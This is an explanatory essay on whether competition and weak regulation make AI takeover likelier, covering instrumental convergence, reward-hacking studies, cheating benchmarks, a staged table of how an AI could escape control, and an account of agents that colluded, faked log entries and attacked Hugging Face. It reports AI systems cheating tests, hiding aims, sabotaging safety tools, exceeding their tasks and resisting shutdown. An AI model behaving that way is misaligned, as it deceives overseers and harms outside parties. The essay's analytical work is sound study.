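# Corporate competition, weak regulation and the argument that AI could overpower humans

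## What does the argument claim?

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, have long argued that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control. One version of the argument adds that conditions in the industry make this more likely than the technology alone would, because a few rival companies build the most capable systems, largely in secret and under few binding rules.

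In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents (systems that complete tasks over many steps, for example by running code or using websites) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of the danger, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that things "would go catastrophically wrong" if humanity built superintelligent AI with current methods. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks such fears are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger.

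Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Developers will build AI that surpasses humans at planning, research and persuasion.
2. Some of this AI may be misaligned: it may pursue something other than what its developer or users intend.
3. A misaligned system of this kind could gain enough power to resist correction.
4. Competition makes developers accept more of this risk than they would alone.
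5. Secrecy hides the danger from people who might act on it.
6. No outside authority is both able and willing to stop the developers.
7. Therefore loss of control becomes more likely.

The argument concludes that AI is more likely to overpower humans under present conditions than it would be if developers of the same technology felt no pressure from rivals, shared their findings and answered to an authority that could stop them. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think this outcome improbable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and others have tried to estimate its probability.

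### The premises and their terms

A developer, in this debate, is one of the few companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The first premise is a forecast of where their work leads, and it matches their stated purpose. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre defines AGI as high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in a single system. Superintelligence is a step beyond: AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (The US administration also uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, which is a different thing.)

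The first premise requires only the three abilities it lists, and of these, progress is easiest to observe in research. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase. However, no system yet designs its own successors without people.

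A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that developers still lack a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals, and that it is increasingly difficult to tell a misaligned agent from an aligned one with current tests. The second premise is only that some systems *may* be misaligned. The philosopher Leonard Dung defends a stronger premise, that developers *will* build misaligned AI because aligning advanced models is an extremely hard technical problem. This is part of Dung's four-premise argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises. Instrumental goals are the usual link between a mistaken aim and a conflict with people. A system pursues these goals, such as money,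 access or continued operation, because they help it achieve other goals.

Loss of control is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions from AI research and from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety, and found no settled one that policymakers could use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting goals and achieving them, so people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time. Under a definition that broad, even a chatbot getting round a single safety rule counts, an example given in *Signals in the Noise* (2026). The International AI Safety Report is much stricter, counting only scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and nobody has a clear way to regain control. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, uses a scale instead. It runs from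 "deviation", which causes harm short of national consequences, through "bounded" loss of control, where containing the damage is difficult but possible, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and of the greatest severity.

For an argument about AI overpowering humans, the useful definition of "loss of control" is the narrow one, in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of their models had acted on their own, beyond their assigned tasks, and TVW mentions models that broke out of containment and hacked into real companies. These incidents were losses of control under the broad definitions, but under the narrow one they would count only if the developers had been unable to stop the models.

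The fourth premise depends on the idea of a race, a stronger form of rivalry in which the advantage of being first is so large that a developer gains by accepting more risk. To establish this premise, evidence has to show that AI companies take more risks because they have rivals. Evidence that they take risks is not enough, because a company without rivals might take the same ones.

Secrecy matters mainly because of internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Business Standard, relaying a report by the news site Axios, describes some unreleased models as far more capable than any available to the public. Without an external audit, in which outsiders assess models or safeguards, the public learns about the most dangerous systems only when the company decides to disclose them. Mail & Guardian's opinion piece *Should humans control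 autonomous AI?* (2026) argues that government oversight will remain fragmented and reactive while frontier development stays behind corporate secrecy or national-security barriers.

Under the sixth premise, an authority may fail to intervene because it lacks the power or because it doesn't use the power it has. In the United States, President Donald Trump chose a voluntary partnership over a strict industry-wide mandate. Developers in the partnership let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. An agency in that position could recognise a danger and still be unable to order a halt. A government that fears falling behind rival states also has a reason not to intervene. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and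 warn of a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules for them.

### What competition and weak regulation can add

The first three premises cover what the AI can do, what it pursues, and whether people could still stop it. Competition, secrecy and missing oversight are conditions outside the AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It treats misalignment as a cause of risk in its own right, and classes competitive pressure, corporate indifference and failed coordination as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

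The argument treats competition as multiplying a risk that already exists. Suppose, purely for illustration, that careful developers would have a 2 per cent chance of building a misaligned system that could resist correction, and that racing doubles it to 4 per cent. If no such system is possible, or if aligning one turns out to be easy under any conditions, the risk is zero and racing does not increase it.

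Histories of corporate misconduct support only part of the argument. Grey and Segerie recount how Ford learned that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in rear-end collisions, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept producing the car. People died because the company faced too little pressure to act on what it knew. The case supports a claim about what firms do when safety is expensive and accountability is weak. It has no bearing on whether a machine could overpower anyone, because the Pinto could not resist a recall.

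The argument does not strictly require corporate competition or weak regulation. Even a developer with a diligent regulator and no competitors could lose control of an AI system if alignment were hard enough and the system capable enough.

The two halves of the argument are connected. A race leaves less time for alignment research and testing, as Grey and Segerie point out, so it raises the chance that companies deploy a misaligned system. Regulation can reduce that chance. Drug companies compete fiercely and are under great pressure to reach the market quickly, yet they seldom race to the bottom on safety. Grey and Segerie credit approval procedures, liability and customers who prefer proven products. If the same is true of AI, competition adds much less danger where rules are strong, so the fourth premise relies on the sixth.

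### Misuse and gradual handover

Misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, is a separate danger that often appears under the same headlines. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. The disclosures of July 2026 also involved hacking, but in those cases the models went beyond what anyone had asked of them. Blocking hostile customers would help against the state-sponsored group but not against a model that exceeds its task while working for its own developer. Racing can also worsen misuse by putting powerful capabilities into the wrong hands before security catches up, so people can argue for regulating AI companies without relying on the possibility of AI takeover.

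The other danger is that people slowly and voluntarily hand over decisions to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight for whatever reason. In an example of the passive kind, Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers to make faster and better decisions. The executive gets an adviser too, repeatedly finds its advice good, and ends up clicking "yes, go ahead". Competition drives every step, and all of this could happen openly with an obedient AI system rather than a misaligned one.

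*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial loss of control, where a system intentionally works against its overseers, from accidental loss of control, which includes overdependence on AI. It recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidental loss of control and escalating measures for the adversarial kind.

Handover can also lead to a takeover, the active form of loss of control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* examines a developer that willingly hands its own AI research over to AI agents. If those agents were misaligned, they could plausibly use their position inside the company to influence the training of more capable successors so that those were misaligned too.

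### Where the argument comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the first premise and a mechanism for it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). Later writers built their case on that condition. Good himself did not oppose building such a machine, and his paper opens by stating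 that human survival depends on building one early.

More than forty years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave a reason to doubt that docility in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", including protecting itself and acquiring resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of a robot that plays chess. A robot that is switched off can't win games, so a capable enough chess robot would try to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it any goal but chess.

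Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas into an argument that superintelligence could lead to catastrophe. In the philosopher Gregor Betz's reconstruction, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the argument rests on three claims: a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth under its control; high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal; and nearly every final goal gives a reason to acquire resources. None of these claims involves companies or regulators. The book discusses competition later, in a section on collaboration. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to that section, if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. The policy researcher Miles Brundage objected in the guide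 that this model may be too simple, since customers might reward safe products and make safety profitable.

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made the companies central to the argument. *Keep The Future Human*'s chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes AGI as the project of a handful of huge private companies racing each other with little meaningful regulation or external oversight. By automating labour, they hope to capture a share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. They also know things that the public does not, because some of them already have the next generation of systems. Aguirre does not expect markets to correct this, since companies have good reason to prevent harm to themselves but much less reason to prevent harm to everyone else. The essay overstates how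 far the industry agrees, though. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that those building advanced AI do not even dispute the risk, but LeCun, who did dispute it, was then chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the companies that the essay lists as pursuing AGI.

Aguirre goes well beyond the numbered premises in claiming that superintelligence would be uncontrollable no matter who built it or how carefully. Aguirre compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws could require the company to do whatever the fern wants, but the fern still would not control it. Aguirre also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many settings as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. The law is less decisive than Aguirre's essay suggests. It applies to steering everything a system does,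 while shutting a system down takes only one switch, provided that the system cannot get round it. Whether it could is the question already raised by the third premise, and Ashby's law does not settle it. Aguirre concedes that the formal results on uncontrollability are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

If Aguirre is right about superintelligence, even careful developers would lose control of it, so rules that only made developers more careful would not be enough. Aguirre therefore proposes preventing such systems through hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a requirement that developers of the most dangerous systems guarantee safety before they begin. Aguirre is less absolute about AGI that falls short of superintelligence. It might go well if its builders proceeded carefully,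 under an agreement among many parties, and kept it from developing further. But a company that expects a rival to take the next step has a strong reason not to stop there.

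## Why might a capable AI act against the people who run it?

Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model attempts a huge number of tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make whatever scored well more likely. The model can learn something different from what its developer wanted, and most explanations of misalignment start from this possibility. Researchers who fear a struggle for control add the argument about instrumental goals.

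### How training can go wrong

Most of what developers care about is hard to score, so they score a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some of these proxies. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores (results on a standard set of test tasks) for competence, and passing automated tests for working code. A proxy can fail even when a person does the scoring. In one early experiment, an AI was supposed to grab a ball with a simulated claw, but it fooled the human observer by hovering the claw in front of the ball.

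When an AI system's score doesn't match its developers' real aim, training favours whatever raises the score. In a boat-racing game, an AI system learned to speed in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. It requires no intention to deceive. Circling scored well, so training made it more likely. Something similar happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted to give it more personality and built a scoring model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, but the scoring model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention them, OpenAI trained new models on those answers, and by early 2026 several versions seemed obsessed with goblins.

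A correct score doesn't remove the problem, because different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When it was moved to surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Pursuing keys and pursuing chests had earned the same points in training, so the score didn't show which goal the agent had learned. This fault is called goal misgeneralisation.

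*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) points out that rewards change a system during training but do not ensure that it will go on pursuing reward afterwards. It might pursue the intended aim, something that happened to accompany that aim, or the score itself. There is some evidence for the last of these. OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's model o3 extra training to find out what it would do when human instructions conflicted with what the program grading it would score highly. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

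Some misalignment is almost certain, then, but it may be trivial. Thorstad notes that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It is harder to say whether the gap between intended and learned goals would be large enough to matter. Some researchers think that human values are fragile, so that an AI whose values lacked a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, might create a future that people would hate. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet AI image generators almost never leave out the nose. They learn faces from a great many examples, and an AI could learn values the same way.

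Grace allows for one exception. A model that understood its own situation might pretend to share its developer's aims until it was free to pursue its own. Those aims could be almost anything, and its behaviour in training would look just like an aligned model's.

### Why different goals might call for the same means

In 2012 Bostrom generalized Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists being switched off into a thesis now known as instrumental convergence. The thesis is that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates: survival, resources, information, greater intelligence, keeping options open, and keeping one's final goals unchanged. The last is a problem for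 developers, who normally retrain a model that behaves badly. An agent that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would have a reason to resist retraining, because it might make fewer afterwards.

LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that this wish comes from a survival instinct, which animals evolved and AI never needed. The counterargument is that the chess robot has a reason to stay on because of its situation, even without a survival instinct.

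Suppose that someone is about to switch off an office robot for the night. If the robot lets this happen, only one outcome is possible: it is off. If it stays on, it can choose between two others, tidying the library and sorting the post. Nobody knows what the robot wants, except that it values one of the three outcomes at 10, another at 5 and the remaining one at 0. There are six possibilities:

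| Value of being off | Value of tidying the library | Value of sorting the post | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six because it leaves two possible outcomes instead of one. With nine tasks to choose from, it would be best in nine cases out of ten. Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where Pac-Man can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple.

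LeCun is right that intelligence alone does not supply a motive, and the table is consistent with that. The table is also far from showing that a robot would seek domination, since one that would rather sort the post than be off has no obvious reason to take over the building. The table also leaves the robot's values to chance, but a developer who could choose them reliably would pick one of the first two rows.

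### What the theorems assume

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this result. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward attached to each state. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

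Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can't influence because it is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over many possible ways of assigning rewards to states. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

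The theorem applies when one action keeps open all the options that another does, or equivalent ones, plus some more. For most reward functions, the action with more options is then at least as good. "Most" here means that, among the versions of any reward function made by shuffling which state gets which reward, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other. The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and always knows what state it is in, and neither is true of real AI systems.

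Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and required only that the decision-maker be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Even a program that picks outcomes at random meets this condition, though one that steers Pac-Man into the ghost whatever its settings does not. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since a useful method can direct an AI towards many different tasks.

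Tarsney's version assumes less about the world, but it does assume that the agent always chooses the option with the best expected result by its own standards. An agent that survives can usually bring about the future that would have followed its destruction by doing nothing, and it can bring about other futures too, so survival rarely leaves it worse off. Tarsney also proved that if nothing is known about an agent's goals, no measure of power can predict its choice between every pair of options. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection against a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants better odds of a few excellent ones, so the two may disagree about which position is more powerful.

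The prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it liked. Nearly any agent of the kind Tarsney describes would be tempted to try, unless its prospects were already very good or it would lose a great deal by trying. In a world full of strong rivals, where nobody can hope for such power, instrumental convergence is a much weaker guide to how an AI would behave.

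### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad, the most thorough critic of these arguments, thinks that they run together three increasingly strong claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good. The argument about AI takeover requires the third. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* makes a similar point about resisting shutdown. To argue from the usefulness of survival to a catastrophe, one has to show that agents weighing all their goals would resist in precisely those situations where their actions would be catastrophic.

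Thorstad also criticises the theorem's reliance on counting states. In one thought experiment, a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, replaces the single "off" state. An agent in Dreamland can only do things like count sheep, and it can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to solve. If a clever agent would instead see that all these states amount to being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. The office robot example has the same problem. If "off" is split into four slightly different ways of being off and the two tasks stay the same, switching off becomes best in four cases out of six.

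A third objection is that shuffling an agent's values can produce values it was never likely to have. If a person values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the two numbers produces a robber. That doesn't mean the person came close to becoming one, since upbringing and moral learning made the first set of values far more likely. Training might do the same for an AI.

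These criticisms show that the theorems cannot establish that a catastrophe would occur without further assumptions about what AI systems will want. Tarsney largely agrees and claims only to have found a grain of truth in the thesis, but adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. The case for concern therefore does not depend on most such agents seeking power. How tightly training controls a model's goals matters more, and judging that requires looking at how models behave.

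### How often current models break rules

In 2023 Rose Hadshar surveyed the field in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*. She found strong experimental evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. Researchers have since learned much more about how AI systems exploit badly specified goals.

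In December 2026 Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI safety and security, launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent.

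Even the lowest rate is too high to ignore. Gray Swan wants a rate very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. An agent that had a hundred chances a day and took 0.8 per cent of them would cheat on more than half of all days.

The figures depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 was again among the best on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, but cheated 11 per cent of the time, while the next most honest model cheated 39 per cent of the time. Cheating also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found flagrant or highly consequential cases of lying about success or weakening oversight in nearly 2 per cent of them.

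It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, but its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI attributes much of the variation to how each developer trains its models. Of the studies Rogero collects, two found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found an exception in one company's models, and another found the opposite.

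How far a model will go is separate from how often it cheats. AISI once mistakenly gave a model a test with no solution. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

### Why cheating is weaker evidence than seeking power

A model that cheats on a task may have no aim beyond a good score. A model seeks power when it tries to gain money, access or freedom from oversight to use later, for an aim that outlasts the task. A model could cheat constantly without resisting being switched off, and a model with long-term aims of its own might never cheat, because it would lose the trust it needed if it were caught. A low cheating rate is therefore welcome, but it can't rule out power-seeking, the more dangerous kind of misalignment.

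*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to testing for instrumental goals. The researchers gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking another team's computing budget without approval and disabling controls that would shut down a machine. The researchers ran every task in eight versions, varying, for example, how clear the rules were and whether the official procedure worked. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

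Whether models took a forbidden shortcut depended most on whether they were stuck. They took it in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was open, and in 37 when the researchers blocked that procedure. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a follow-up, Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the obstacle.

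This looks like corner-cutting under pressure, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. But where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points more often when it helped with the task than when it served no purpose. This is a weak form of what instrumental convergence predicts, and it falls far short of what Thorstad asks for.

In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026), Mia Hopman and colleagues tested for scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. Their realistic scenarios gave agents opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals from change. According to a summary by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, scheming was rare but depended strongly on whether the instructions encouraged the model to act independently. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection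 of real incidents by the independent testing organisation METR, includes 25 in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived people, but none in which it effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record of what it had done.

Still, learning to cheat may lead a model to worse behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also hid its aims. When the researchers asked it for help with code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to do either. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced these effects. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that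 regards cheating as permitted is less likely to generalise from it to other bad behaviour.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after a model was trained on examples of cheating that did minor harm, its rate of successful cheating on tasks involving serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the increase may be smaller elsewhere. In both experiments the researchers set out to produce a cheating model. Developers normally try to avoid producing one, but as Rogero points out, any cheating that goes unnoticed in ordinary training earns reward and becomes more likely.

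### Do capable models have goals in the dangerous sense?

Grace argues that "goal-directed" has several meanings, and that the case for AI takeover switches between them. In the strict sense, a goal-directed system always does whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences, so it has a reason to control anything that could affect them. In a looser sense, a system pushes towards a goal in many circumstances without seizing every opportunity, and Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents. A thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent, and a thermostat that also opened windows and bought better insulation would be somewhat stronger. An AI whose job was to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a good executive, yet never consider manipulating everyone's brains, because it didn't learn that pattern of behaviour.

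Companies pay for AI because it can pursue an objective without constant direction, and the looser kind of goal-directedness is often enough for that. Grace thinks the market may not favour the extreme kind, for the same reason that employers tend to prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unpredictable ways. Some argue on theoretical grounds that systems with inconsistent preferences would make themselves more consistent over time. Grace doubts that they would reliably succeed, because a system can fix one inconsistency and leave another just as bad.

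The objection has held up fairly well. Since Grace wrote, developers have built agents that plan and act over many steps, so goal-directedness in the looser sense is now common. But the models in *Instrumental Choices* behaved much more like pseudo-agents than like relentless maximisers. They mostly tried the official procedure first and cut corners when it failed. The objection cannot show that this will last. Grace expects the market to produce more agency than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people who neither buy nor sell the AI.

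A more optimistic view is that current training already produces cooperative models. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, citing needless harm. Early AI systems needed their goals written as crude formulas, but a language model can understand what people mean.

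A model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. In tests by METR in 2025, which Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts at a task. It cheated just as often when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and in 95 per cent of attempts when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

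The low rates of the best models on Gray Swan's tracker are better evidence for the optimists, since they come from what models did. If developers can bring cheating down to 0.8 per cent, it is not an unavoidable result of capability. It is uncertain how deep the improvement goes. After standard corrective training, Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. If developers penalise cheating they find in a model's written reasoning during training, the model can continue cheating without revealing it in that reasoning.

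Shutdown tests have a similar gap. *ShutdownMod* (2026) checks whether agents comply with a request to stop, but an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would pass. The test also covers only goals that agents receive as part of a task, and an agent with a misaligned goal from training might resist more. The office tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were deliberately low-stakes, with no live users and no irreversible consequences. A model hiding its aims would have little reason to reveal them over a 500-credit shortfall. If Tarsney is right that near-absolute power is what would tempt most agents, good behaviour in tests like these is only limited evidence of how a model would behave if it could take control.

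## How could an AI escape control and become too powerful to stop?

A misaligned AI with a reason to take control would still have to get past its developer's limits, keep running after people wanted it stopped, gather resources and influence, and then withstand a determined effort to shut it down. People could block it at any of these stages.

| Stage | What the AI would need | What could prevent it | Evidence by December 2026 |
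|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping the developer's limits | A gap in the barriers, and time before anyone notices | Test computers with no internet connection; live monitoring | Observed |
| Continuing to run | A copy of itself on suitable hardware elsewhere, or a hidden place on the developer's own machines | Close protection of model files; a record of what every chip is doing | Tests with small models |
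| Gaining resources and influence | Money, computing power and people willing to help | Identity checks; human approval of large payments and decisions | Some of the abilities, measured separately |
| Defeating shutdown | Copies that people can't reach, or so much dependence on the AI that people won't act | Rehearsed shutdown plans; backup systems that work without the AI | None: conjecture |

The stages do not have to happen in this order. An AI that a company trusted with its research could gain a lot of influence before it escaped.

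### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a round of tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking ability. Each task identifies a weakness in some software, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some running its model GPT-5.6 Sol and others an unreleased prototype that the company called highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation.

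Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness they named could not be used to break in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in an internal system they all used, and turned part of that system into a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

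Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they then spent nearly all their effort trying to get round this check. As far as the investigators know, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

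That was also why about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for clues about the scorer. Early reports said they wanted to steal the answers, but they already had those. As the attack took off, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

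The agents were surprisingly well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their own. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, occasionally under heavy pressure from agents acting as recruiters. A number of these volunteers crashed or ended their own runs as a result, and the joint project carried on without them. Omohundro's chess robot would not have done this, because it protects itself so that it can go on winning.

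At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a person. They did not alter their written reasoning, which could have revealed the tampering to anyone who read it.

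Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test, and that the company learned of the breach about a week late, after Hugging Face had announced it. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions by the AI agents in two and a half days, or about five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents also compromised accounts on four other platforms.

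OpenAI says it has since improved the isolation of its test systems and now watches agents' reasoning and actions more closely. Such measures can work even if alignment remains unsolved. For example, an agent on a computer with no route to the internet can't attack another company online.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and investigated only part of the incident. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad outline is sound, but some of the percentages may be inaccurate.

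### How serious a warning was it?

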